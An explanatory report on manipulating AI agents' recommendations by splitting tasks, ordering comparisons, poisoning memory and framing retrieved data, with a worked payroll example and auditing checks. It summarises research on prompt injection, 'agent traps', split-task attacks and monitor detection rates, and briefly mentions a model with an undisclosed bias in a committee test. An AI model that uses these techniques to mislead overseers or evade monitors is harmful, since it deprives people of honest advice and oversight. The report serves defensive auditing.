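# Task decomposition, feedback shaping and data framing: how an AI agent's recommendations are manipulated and how to check for it

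## How an AI agent reaches a recommendation and who can influence it

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as search, to complete a task or advise on a decision. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) gives everyday examples of agents that hunt for online deals, plan trips, draft insurance claims or produce a first reading of a medical scan. Somebody then acts on the result. The overseer is the person or body accountable for what the agent recommends.

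Someone can steer an AI agent's recommendation in three ways without breaking into the model. Task decomposition means dividing a question or job into parts that are handled separately. It becomes manipulation when someone chooses the division to predetermine the result or hide the purpose. Feedback shaping means supplying ratings, rewards, examples or stored preferences so that the agent comes to favour a chosen outcome. Data framing means deciding what information reaches the agent (source selection) and how to word and arrange it (presentation). A manipulator is anyone who steers the recommendation toward an outcome the overseer did not intend, whether an insider, a seller or a stranger.

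Task decomposition, feedback shaping and data framing all have innocent uses. Large questions need dividing, models learn from feedback, and somebody has to decide what an agent reads. So an auditor who finds that an employee split up a question or picked the sources has not yet found anything wrong.

### One recommendation, from question to approval

For example, a firm needs to choose a payroll supplier from three candidates: Alder, Birch and Cedar. An employee in the payroll department asks the firm's agent which one to choose. The finance director, who will sign the contract, is the overseer.

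The employee starts by writing the task. Gabison and Xian, who analyze the AI agent as a lawyer would analyze a person hired to act for someone else, point out that it is impractical to anticipate every situation in an instruction, so every task leaves gaps. For example, the "best" supplier could mean the cheapest, the quickest to install, or the one least likely to pay people the wrong amount. If the employee doesn't specify which, the agent will choose, and the finance director may never learn that there was a choice to make.

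The employee or the agent then divides the task into sub-tasks, such as comparing price, security, support and the move from the old system. In larger systems, one agent, the orchestrator, assigns the sub-tasks to other agents and combines their answers. Suppose the first sub-task is to drop any supplier that cannot start by 1 March, and only Cedar can. Cedar is then the only supplier left in the price comparison. The firm may really need to start by 1 March, or the employee may have picked the date because Cedar could meet it.

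For each sub-task, the model uses the information in its context, which is all the text it is given when it produces an answer, including the instructions, earlier messages and any documents the agent has fetched. Retrieval is the step in which a search or ranking system picks documents and places them in the context. There may be hundreds of pages about Birch, but only a handful are retrieved. Apart from what the model absorbed in training, those pages are all the information the agent has about Birch.

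Wording and order also affect an agent's recommendations, although people who delegate a decision assume that arbitrary ordering and irrelevant framing won't affect the result. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes ABxLab, a testbed that varies cues such as appeals to authority, signs of popularity and claims of scarcity while an agent makes consumer choices. In the experiments, outside influences affected the agents' choices significantly more than people's.

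The answer can also depend on the agent's memory, which consists of notes it kept from sessions before the employee typed anything. If a colleague told the agent in spring that the firm likes suppliers with a local support desk, that preference can enter the context in autumn without anyone repeating it. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes how an adversary can persistently change an agent's behaviour by getting instructions or preferences into its memory or into earlier messages in the same thread.

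Preference training, which adjusts a model towards the kinds of answers that people or graders rated higher, happens earlier still, usually at the developer and long before the firm has a payroll question. If the raters tended to reward answers that favoured large, established vendors, the model may also favour such vendors when it compares suppliers the raters had never heard of. The finance director may have written none of the material that shapes the agent's goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, describes an AI's goals as generalisations from the training data, the examples and rewards of alignment training, the examples and rewards of training on tasks with checkable answers, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's prompt and the environment.

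The finance director does get the write-up, a page recommending Cedar, with reasons. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts held in Valencia in March 2026. They warn that a supervisor may see only the final output and miss important earlier events, such as those in a retrieval step or a delegated sub-task, and that another company may hold the logs. A confident write-up also encourages automation bias, the habit of trusting an answer because a machine gave it. Gabison and Xian add that when an orchestrator directs other agents, the human may communicate only with the orchestrator and has less control over the agents beneath it.

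The table marks where each technique acts on this path, and who can reach that point in the payroll case.

| Stage | Technique | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and dividing the question | Task decomposition | The employee; whoever configured how the agent plans its work |
| Retrieval | Data framing (source selection) | The operator of the search system; the employee, by attaching files; sellers and members of the public, by publishing pages that the search may find |
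| Reading the documents | Data framing (presentation) | The sellers; anyone who can post on a public page; an employee who summarises documents for the agent |
| Memory | Feedback shaping | Anyone whose sessions with the agent leave notes behind |
| Preference training | Feedback shaping | The raters; the developer that recruits and instructs them |
| Write-up and approval | No new steering needed; earlier choices drop out of sight | The employee who forwards the result; the finance director |

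The right-hand column includes strangers because they can also influence an agent. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* points out that anyone who can write a public review, post a comment or send a calendar invitation can put text in front of an agent, including text meant to misdirect it. Employees still have the most ways to influence it, since they can word the question, divide it, attach the files, correct the agent's drafts and forward the answer. According to a viewpoint article published by INFORMS (2025), the operations research society, AI in theory lets chief executives see more of what their departments do, but in practice the departments use it directly and their staff can exploit it strategically in their dealings with top management. Separation of duties is a long-standing remedy for this kind of problem, but it only works if the firm knows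 which duties to separate.

Often, no single party built the whole path to an agent's recommendation. Jenkins and colleagues note that one deployed agent may combine a base model, an orchestration framework, plugins, a retrieval system, user-specific memory and sub-agents, each from a different contributor. The finance director can question the employee but would find it harder to question the raters.

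### Where influence becomes manipulation

An agent should change its advice when the relevant evidence changes. If Birch loses its customers' bank details in a security breach, the agent should reconsider recommending Birch. A recommendation that no evidence could change would be worthless. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and users to get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to get behaviour that is not allowed. An agent needs plenty of authorised steerability and as little unauthorised steerability as possible, but both depend on the same responsiveness.

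Philosophers have long tried to distinguish persuasion from manipulation between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to give Tonya good reasons for doing X rather than Y and turns to other tactics, such as exaggerating the advantages of X and understating its drawbacks. Jenkins and colleagues adopt a three-part distinction. Coercion restricts a person's acceptable alternatives, persuasion appeals openly to their capacity for conscious deliberation, and manipulation covertly subverts their decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a test that is easier to apply. Rational persuasion works only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens that scrutiny.

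These definitions need adjusting when an agent makes the recommendation. The agent may have weighed everything in its context well, but someone has still avoided the overseer's scrutiny, since the finance director would have examined the evidence more closely if they had known who chose it. Influence on a recommendation therefore becomes manipulation when someone selects data, divides a task or rates the agent's work in order to favour an outcome the overseer did not intend, and the overseer believes that choice was neutral.

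Suppose Birch publishes a brochure in which every statement is true but, as readers would expect of a brochure, its slow telephone support goes unmentioned. If the agent's write-up attributes the claims to Birch, the finance director can discount them as usual, and this is open persuasion. If the agent instead states without attribution that Birch has the strongest reporting tools of the three, the seller's selection looks like the agent's own finding. Birch did nothing wrong and nobody manipulated the agent, yet the finance director is as badly placed as if someone had. Jenkins and colleagues allow for this kind of problem by listing, besides attackers, non-adversarial third parties such as advertisers, platform operators and tool providers, who shape an agent's behaviour through contract terms, default settings or commercial incentives.

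The employee who lists only favourable reports is harder to classify. Suppose the employee gives the agent four accurate, positive reports on Cedar and leaves out two critical ones. If the covering note to the finance director describes the four as the case for Cedar, the employee is acting as an advocate. If the note describes them as "the available reports", the employee is a manipulator. Inspecting the files wouldn't reveal the difference, because it lies in what the employee told the finance director. If the employee had never come across the critical reports, the selection would still be biased but, as with the brochure, there would be no manipulator. Intent determines whether anyone deserves discipline, but it doesn't affect whether the recommendation is sound, so an auditor should correct the evidence without waiting for proof of intent.

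One objection is that this definition depends too much on what the overseer believes. A finance director who never asks where information came from will assume every selection of it is neutral, so on a strict reading many of the people who supply it would count as manipulators. The condition about purpose excludes most of them. For the rest, the sensible standard is what the overseer was entitled to assume. An overseer is entitled to expect a neutral selection from a document headed "supplier comparison", but not from a brochure.

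### Why a filter for hidden commands can miss all this

The best-known attack on AI agents is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides commands in text the agent reads. The US standards institute NIST describes tests in which an agent working on a legitimate task encounters data containing such an attack, and fails if it carries out the attacker's task instead. The attack can work because a language model receives instructions and documents together, as text in one context, and can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction.

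*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues posted on the research repository SSRN in March 2026, cites an experiment on 280 web pages in which instructions hidden in the page code altered models' summaries in 15 to 29% of cases, depending on the model. Defenders can use filters that scan incoming text for anything resembling a command.

Such a filter would catch little in the payroll case. A glowing report on Cedar contains no command. Neither do the two critical reports that the employee left out, and the filter could not have read them because it inspects only the documents that arrive. A sub-task about starting dates is an ordinary request. Ratings from preference training do not appear in the context because their effect is already in the model. Franklin and colleagues describe manipulation through wording that corrupts an agent's reasoning "without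 issuing overt commands" and can therefore evade safety filters designed for overt ones. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) similarly separates attacks that compromise what an agent perceives from those that compromise the instructions it receives.

The families can produce recommendations that look alike. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent three candidates to choose from, much as in the payroll case, and let one seller write content associated with its own product. The seller knew nothing about the user and could not change the public facts about any candidate. Its content contained general directions that led the agent to promote the product, connect it with the user's private requirements and offer help with the next steps. Simulated users then chose that product more often in all 18 combinations of test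 environment and user model, with average gains of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. These users were language models, so the figures don't predict how a finance director would behave. The attack counts as prompt injection because the content gave the agent directions, which a filter might find. But the agent's proposal could still be relevant to the task and based on real properties of the product, so a reader who saw only the proposal would have little reason to object.

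### Where the techniques sit among known attacks

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks on agents by the part of the agent's work they target. They call these attacks "traps", meaning content placed in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect a visiting agent. Content injection traps target perception by hiding commands where software reads but people do not look. Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning through wording and framing. Cognitive state traps target memory and learning. Behavioural control traps target action, using explicit commands to make the agent leak private data, for example. Systemic traps work on many agents at once. Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to manipulate the person who approves its work, for instance by wearing that person down with requests or by producing technical summaries that a non-expert will approve without scrutiny.

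The categories do not correspond one-to-one with task decomposition, feedback shaping and data framing. Data framing is mostly semantic manipulation, which includes biased phrasing, but false documents planted in a collection the agent searches count as a cognitive state trap. Feedback shaping also falls mainly under cognitive state traps. Franklin and colleagues discuss corrupted examples and reward signals in that category, along with a proof that strategically manipulated preference ratings can worsen the behaviour of a model that keeps learning from them.

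They call two of the six categories, systemic and human-in-the-loop, "a more theoretical attack surface" and expect it to emerge as economies of agents grow. But Franklin wrote on X that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. Both statements can be true, since a proof of concept shows that an attack can work once, under conditions the researcher arranged. For the human-in-the-loop category, the paper's early evidence is an incident report in which hidden text led AI summarisers to pass on harmful commands as repair instructions. The paper describes systematic targeting of the overseer as largely unexplored. An auditor should go by the paper's wording rather than Franklin's.

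Task decomposition fits Franklin and colleagues' list of traps worst. The nearest entry is a systemic trap, which they call "more hypothetical" at present, in which an attacker scatters harmless-looking fragments across several sources and the agents put them together. It also differs from what the payroll employee can do, because the listed traps are all content planted for an agent to find. An employee who asks about starting dates before prices plants no content and only uses the agent in the ordinary way, with the permissions the job requires.

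## Checking how the question was divided and in what order it was decided

The way a person divides a decision can determine its result, so an agent can answer every sub-task honestly and correctly and still give a recommendation that someone fixed in advance. An auditor therefore needs the list of sub-tasks, the order in which the agent answered them and the rule it used to combine the answers.

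Suppose the payroll agent compares Alder, Birch and Cedar on three criteria and ranks them as follows.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| Security | Birch | Cedar | Alder |
| Service | Cedar | Alder | Birch |

Nobody disputes these rankings, but the agent still needs a rule for combining them. Suppose it compares two suppliers at a time and keeps the one that does better on at least two of the three criteria. Alder beats Birch on cost and service, Birch beats Cedar on cost and security, and Cedar beats Alder on security and service. The results form a cycle, so the recommendation depends on which pair the agent compares first.

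| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch and Cedar | Birch | Birch and Alder | Alder |
| Alder and Cedar | Cedar | Cedar and Birch | Birch |
| Alder and Birch | Alder | Alder and Cedar | Cedar |

The supplier that enters the comparison last always wins. An employee who favours Cedar only has to get the agent to compare Alder and Birch first, which looks like an ordinary way of shortening the list.

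*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this problem to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox. In political science, the agenda-setter is whoever controls the options and the order of votes.

In the payroll example, each supplier comes first once, second once and third once. No rule that uses only the rankings and treats all criteria and all suppliers alike can separate them. The agent should report a tie and ask for more information, such as how much more Cedar costs or whether the firm cares more about security than service. That priority is for the finance director to decide. Comparing the suppliers in pairs hides the tie and produces a confident recommendation.

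The employee could also favour Cedar without changing the order. Suppose the agent gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so that all three suppliers score three. The employee then splits service into "support desk" and "account management", and the suppliers rank the same on both as they did on service. Cedar now has five points, Alder four and Birch three, only because service counts twice.

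### Majorities that contradict each other

A related problem arises when several sub-agents vote. Suppose the firm will buy Cedar's system only if it is secure and within budget, and three sub-agents assess both conditions.

| | Secure? | Within budget? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Sub-agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

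If the orchestrator counts votes on each condition, both pass by two to one and it recommends buying, but if it counts overall verdicts, buying loses by two to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Each sub-agent's verdict follows from its own answers, and the contradiction appears only when the orchestrator combines the votes.

Both procedures have merit. Voting on the conditions gives the finance director a recommendation that follows from its stated reasons, while voting on the verdict blocks a purchase that most of the assessors think fails one of the firm's requirements. But someone who sees or can guess the answers before picking the procedure can manipulate the recommendation. A write-up saying that the sub-agents found Cedar secure and affordable would accurately report the majorities but omit that two of the three sub-agents were against buying.

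The outcome also depends on the threshold. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes several rules for groups of agents, including majority consensus (50%), supermajority consensus (66%), unanimity, simple and ranked voting, and a judge agent that reads the final answers and writes a new one. In the example, both conditions pass under a majority or supermajority rule, and both fail under unanimity. A judge agent might notice the contradiction, or it might write a summary that glosses over it.

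### An agenda designed for a flying club

In the best-known attempt to use an agenda this way on real people, Plott and Levine designed an order of votes to steer their flying club towards the aircraft fleet they preferred. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes how they had an opportunity to shape the agenda when the large club was about to choose the fleet's size and composition. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong, conflicting opinions about the rest. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote.

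Levine and Plott's working paper (1975) combined this real case with several series of experiments. These were necessary because a single meeting is weak evidence. Nobody can send the same members back to vote in a different order and see whether they choose different aircraft.

Plott and Levine concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not know the limits of that range and had not identified the exact principles behind the influence. Their work is therefore a reason to check the agenda, but it does not include a figure for how often an agenda changes a result.

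Later theory suggests that an agenda-setter's influence depends heavily on how people vote. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, describes a considerable theoretical literature in which an agenda-setter has near-dictatorial influence if everyone votes sincerely, and much less if everyone votes strategically. The article adds that this literature considered only one type of agenda, and that agenda-setters regain some influence over strategic voters when the theory includes all the types in common parliamentary use.

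Suppose three managers replace the three criteria in the payroll example. Each manager cares about one criterion, and the first vote is between Alder and Birch. The cost manager likes Alder best but can see that it would then lose to Cedar, the cost manager's last choice. So the cost manager votes for Birch, which wins the first round and then beats Cedar, and the employee's plan fails.

Sub-agents normally have no such defence. A sub-agent that compares two suppliers' prices reports which is cheaper, without considering which supplier comes next. This is sincere voting, and in theory the agenda-setter has the most power when voters behave this way. An agent will also usually follow the order in its instructions, whereas members of a club can object to the order of votes.

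### Cycles in language models' own judgements

The payroll cycle came from combining three rankings that were each consistent, so it required no fault in the model. A language model can also produce a cycle when it judges each option as a whole, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Preferences without such cycles are called transitive. A manipulator who knew about such a cycle could exploit the order of comparisons even if the task had only one criterion.

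Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in two older OpenAI models. The judge model read an instruction and compared answers from three other models, two at a time. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on about 4 to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on about 21 to 23%. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were most common when the three answers came from models of similar ability.

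Xu and colleagues found no outright cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. That is reassuring for someone ranking models, but a firm choosing a payroll supplier makes one decision, so the rate of cycles on individual instructions is more relevant to it.

A low average rate of cycles can also hide how many cases contain at least one. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four older models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On average only 0.8 to 4.1% of the possible triples formed a cycle, but 33 to 67% of documents had at least one, depending on the model and the criterion. Eight summaries make 56 triples, which gives even a fairly consistent judge many chances to produce a cycle. A longer list of suppliers would also create more chances for a cycle.

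Experiments on newer models disagree, partly because they test different kinds of judgment. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, judge which of two school texts was easier to understand and which of two student essays was better. Every model had a strict cycle rate of 0.0%. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models investments that differed only in expected return and risk, and found transitivity at or near its maximum. By contrast, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when they judged long answers to questions.

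Moral trade-offs produced the least consistent choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model worked through 12 sets of comparisons. A single ranking fit the model's majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets. Only 8 sets met a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and 6 meeting the stricter test.

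A supplier decision probably falls between these cases, because it has measurable parts, such as price, but also sets one value against another, as the moral choices did. Wasson and colleagues took each model's choice from its first word-fragment, before any reasoning, so their figures may overstate the problem for an agent that reasons first. But reasoning isn't a sure remedy. When Xu and colleagues had their judges reason step by step, the effect of position shrank but non-transitive preferences became more common. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

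Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles, but they counted a verdict that flipped when the two texts changed places as a tie. Most of the remaining inconsistency involved ties, where the model couldn't separate A from B or B from C but preferred A to C. They regard this as reasonable, since two small differences can add up to a noticeable one. An agenda-setter can still exploit it if the later entrant wins ties. B then replaces A, C replaces B, and the agent recommends C although it would have chosen A over C directly.

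Researchers also disagree about where cycles come from. Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare every pair in sets of 50 items, and found more inconsistency than any single ranking with random noise could explain. In a runaway-car dilemma, one model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model has absorbed several consistent rankings from people with different values, and that its answers combine them much as an election combines voters' preferences. Wasson and colleagues tested a mixture of consistent rankings on their own data, and it fitted only 13 of the 60 sets. The order of comparisons can decide the outcome under either explanation, so an auditor doesn't need to know which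 is right.

### Agents that delegate

Some agents already choose by tournament. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) presents a framework in which a person describes their priorities and a language model searches for the best item. One version compares items in a tournament, because a model may be unable to pick the best item from a long list in a single call. The person using such a system might not know that a tournament took place.

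Agents can also lose evidence when they delegate work. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that facts drop out as agents discuss a question, and that the group can then reach a wrong judgement even where the same model succeeds with the full context. *DiscernBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in institutional settings, argues that evaluators should examine both whether a system's final answer is correct and how the system passes on, suppresses or unevenly weights intermediate judgements.

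No published experiment appears to have tested deliberate agenda-setting against AI agents. The closest is a committee task in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), in which five models privately rate four candidates for a keynote speech, discuss them for two rounds and rate them again. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, has an undisclosed affiliation with the weakest candidate. The criteria and the sequence of phases are the same for everyone, so the task measures what a biased member can do by talking and scoring, but not by setting the agenda.

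The case for checking agendas therefore rests on arithmetic, experiments with people and the inconsistencies researchers have measured in models. The arithmetic is certain, but we can't tell from it how often real supplier decisions contain a cycle. If one supplier is clearly better on most criteria, the order of comparisons won't matter.

### Checks and what they cost

The easiest check is to fix the aggregation rule, the rule for combining answers, before anyone sees an answer. The finance director writes down the criteria, their weights, any minimum requirements and what happens in a tie. An auditor can then compare the date of that note with the date of the agent's first results. However, the finance director has to make some hard choices early, and a rule written before seeing any answers may fit badly. Changing it later is acceptable if the record shows who changed it, why, and which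 supplier would have won under the old rule.

Some rules for combining scores are harder to manipulate than others. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that a panel member who thinks the others' estimates are too low can raise an average by overstating their own. Suppose three sub-agents' honest scores for Cedar would be 6, 6 and 8, but the third, supplied by Cedar's maker, reports 10. The average rises from 6.7 to 7.3, while the median, the middle score, stays at 6.

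In one more run, the auditor can give a single agent the three suppliers, all the criteria and the original documents, and ask it to compare all the suppliers at once. If the answer differs from the divided version, the auditor should find out which step caused the difference. This run also helps to catch facts that sub-agents dropped. It removes the effect of the order in which suppliers were compared, but their position in the list can still affect the answer, so the auditor should shuffle the list and repeat the run.

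Comparing all the options at once works less well when the list is long. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), a small older model, Llama-3.1-8B, did better when it selected in stages from small groups, or when its answers were combined over several orderings of the list. The advantage over a single comparison grew with the number of options. However, when selection happens in stages, whoever forms the groups can influence the result. Grouping the options at random, and repeating this a few times, takes that choice away from anyone with an interest in the result.

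The auditor can work out the outcome of every order without rerunning the whole process each time, by comparing every pair once and saving the verdicts. Each comparison should take place in a fresh context, so that earlier verdicts cannot influence later ones. Presenting each pair both ways round doubles the number of runs.

| Options | Possible orders | Pairs to compare | Runs with each pair both ways round |
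|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,814,400 | 45 | 90 |

*Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) also notes, as a drawback of its more robust methods, that the work grows with the square of the number of options. For a shortlist of suppliers, the work is trivial.

If the saved verdicts show that one supplier beats every other, that supplier wins in any order, because it wins every comparison it is in. If no supplier beats all the others and there are no ties, at least three suppliers could win under some order, and the auditor should ask who chose the order the agent used.

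For longer lists, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend the coefficient of consistency, a measure that statisticians devised for human judges. It counts cycles of three, divides by the largest number possible for a list of that length, and subtracts the result from 1. The number of cycles is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

where *n* is the number of options and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the number of comparisons that option *i* wins. In the payroll example each supplier wins once, so *T* is 1, the maximum for three options, and the coefficient is 0. Had Alder beaten both of the others, *T* would be 0 and the coefficient 1.

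A high coefficient doesn't make a recommendation sound because, as Pokharel and colleagues warn, the coefficient cannot detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias. A model that always prefers the largest vendor would score 1. Consistency within one run also doesn't guarantee the same ranking in the next, and the researchers advise measuring both consistency within a run and stability between runs. Among the three small models they tested on housing and emergency-room priorities, Qwen gave the most stable rankings between runs but was the least consistent within a run on three of the four datasets.

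None of these calculations can show that someone chose the wrong sub-questions. To catch that, the firm needs someone with no stake in the result to write them, or at least review them before the agent starts. This check takes the most staff time, and it may sacrifice expertise, because the payroll employee knows better than anyone what a payroll system has to do. As a workable compromise, the employee can list the firm's needs, and a colleague from another department who doesn't know which supplier the employee prefers can turn them into sub-questions.

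The colleague should look for criteria that overlap, as "support desk" and "account management" did, and for early requirements that rule out all but one supplier, such as the 1 March starting date. Moving that requirement from the first sub-task to the last would let the finance director see what the firm gives up by insisting on it. Levine and Plott similarly observed in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) that human groups often narrow the options before the formal choice begins, through a committee report, by common consent or at the chairman's initiative. An auditor who examines only the final comparison would miss this earlier narrowing.

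For a large contract, two people can each divide the question independently, and the agent can run both versions. If both lead to Cedar, the finance director has less reason to worry about how the employee divided it. If they lead to different suppliers, the choice depends on priorities the finance director hasn't set yet.

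## Reviewing a task that arrives in separate pieces

An auditor needs the whole list of sub-tasks to check their order and weighting. But someone can give the agent a job in pieces, in sessions weeks apart, so that no reviewer ever sees that list.

Suppose the payroll firm lets a department manager approve contracts of up to €50,000. Larger contracts go to the finance director, who requires a comparison of three suppliers. In March the employee asks the agent to recommend a payroll system for the northern office, and the manager approves a €20,000 contract with Cedar. In June the employee asks which system would suit the southern office, given that the northern one uses Cedar. The agent recommends Cedar again, for another €20,000. In September the two offices need a support contract, which only Cedar sells, for another €20,000.

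Each recommendation is sensible and each price is within the manager's limit. But the firm has now committed €60,000 to Cedar without the comparison the finance director would have demanded. The manager could not have found the problem by reading any one request more carefully, because it arises only when the requests are combined. This matches the definition of a split attack in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), in which requests together achieve a harmful goal that none achieves alone. Isak and Dressman found in *Magnet* (2026) that splitting also weakens the safeguards of some AI models.

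### Two older rules against splitting

Public bodies in the EU must follow set procedures when a contract's value reaches a threshold, so anyone who wants to avoid those procedures has a reason to split the contract. Article 5 of Directive 2014/24/EU, *Methods for calculating the estimated value of procurement*, makes this difficult. The body must estimate the total amount payable, including options and renewals. If it divides a work or service into lots, it must add up their values. If the total reaches the threshold, the directive applies to each lot, with a limited exception for small lots. For regular or renewable contracts, the body must add together a year's contracts of the same type. It must also combine the purchases of its separate units, unless a unit is independently responsible for its own buying.

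The article bans splitting a purchase if this has "the effect" of taking it outside the directive, "unless justified by objective reasons", so an auditor doesn't need to prove a motive. The European Central Bank's rule, *Calculation of the estimated value of a contract*, bans splitting only when it is done "with the intention of avoiding" the bank's procedures. The directive still applies. The European Commission proposed a replacement in September 2026, but the EU institutions aim to finish negotiations by the end of 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act*.

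US law bans a similar practice with cash. Banks must report certain cash transactions to the government, and some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. 31 U.S.C. 5324, published on govinfo as *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules, or to attempt or assist this. The ban covers transactions with "one or more" institutions, so using several banks is no defence. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. A shopkeeper who makes small deposits of each day's takings commits no offence, because they aren't trying to avoid a report.

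| | EU public contracts | US cash transactions | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | Determines whether the directive applies | No minimum for the basic offence; a pattern of illegal activity above $100,000 in a year raises the penalty | Useful where the pieces commit money |
| Common purpose | Lots of one work or service; similar supplies; contracts of the same type | Evading the report | The main test: do the pieces serve one decision? |
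| Intent | Not needed for the ban on subdividing | Essential | Needed for discipline, but not for opening a review |

The common-purpose criterion applies best to agent tasks, because many of them have no price to add up. For those tasks, the firm has to write down which outcomes require reviewing all the pieces together, such as one supplier serving several offices.

The directive's effect test is also a better model than the cash rule's intent test for deciding when to open a review, because an honest employee only has to give an explanation. The exception for objective reasons allows for this. The employee might explain, for example, that the southern office didn't exist in March.

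### Putting the pieces back together

The reviewer starts by linking requests by requester, project and time, because any one of these alone can miss related requests. Linking by requester misses the June request if a colleague makes it, and linking by project misses it if the employee files it under a new project name. The Cedar requests span about six months, so a monthly review would miss the pattern, but the directive's 12-month period would cover it. When an orchestrator passes work to sub-agents, the sub-agents' requests should carry the name of the person who started the job.

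The employee should also record the purpose of each request, including which decision it serves. If the March record reads "a payroll system for the northern office only", a reviewer can see in June that the job has grown. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) proposes a similar check for agents, in which a monitor compares their conduct with the task the user delegated and looks for expanded roles and rewritten goals. However, people can lie about their purpose. Isak and Dressman consider stated intent easy to disguise and prefer to track what the agent has produced. Reviewers can therefore compare the recorded purpose with the results, but it isn't evidence of good faith.

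The next step is to judge the accumulated record. In Isak and Dressman's method, experts list the components of each outcome they want to prevent. A language model reads the agent's output from each session and records any components it finds under the user's ID. Later harmless sessions don't erase them. The system raises an alarm once the user has collected a preset share of an outcome's components. In a test on 336 scenarios, this method caught 75% of attacks, while a monitor that judged each session separately caught 45%.

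The payroll firm could list three components: a contract chosen without comparing alternatives, a second contract justified by compatibility with the first, and a third that only the same supplier can fulfil. But the method finds only combinations that someone listed in advance.

Doubtful cases then go to a person who can ask the employee for reasons and order a proper comparison of suppliers. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* advises using a monitor's labels to support a decision, not to trigger automatic punishment or prove malice.

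### How much monitors catch

Recent studies have measured how well monitors detect split tasks, but mostly for harmful jobs such as cyberattacks. The detection rates they report are therefore only a rough guide to how well a monitor would detect a steered supplier recommendation.

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on about 6,200 synthetic conversations between users and agents, including split tasks and honest versions of them. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) used 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases, and half of the harmless cases resembled attacks. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) grouped similar conversations from different accounts and had a language model examine the suspicious groups. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) linked requests by their content, with no information about users.

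| Study | What the monitor used | Split tasks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | Current message | 78% | At most 10% |
| Pramod and colleagues | Whole conversation so far | 96% | At most 10% |
| Azarafrooz | Each session separately | 54% | 21% on ordinary work, 64% on look-alikes |
| Azarafrooz | All sessions in full | 50% | 0% on ordinary work, 50% on look-alikes |
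| Azarafrooz | Up to 50 selected messages from all sessions | 73% | 0% on ordinary work, 21% on look-alikes |
| Brown and colleagues | One conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| Brown and colleagues | Similar conversations across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| Sun, Li and colleagues | Similar requests, no user data | About 77% | Under 0.2% of requests |

Within each study, the best result came from a monitor that combined pieces. The rows are not directly comparable, because the studies used different attacks and counted false alarms differently.

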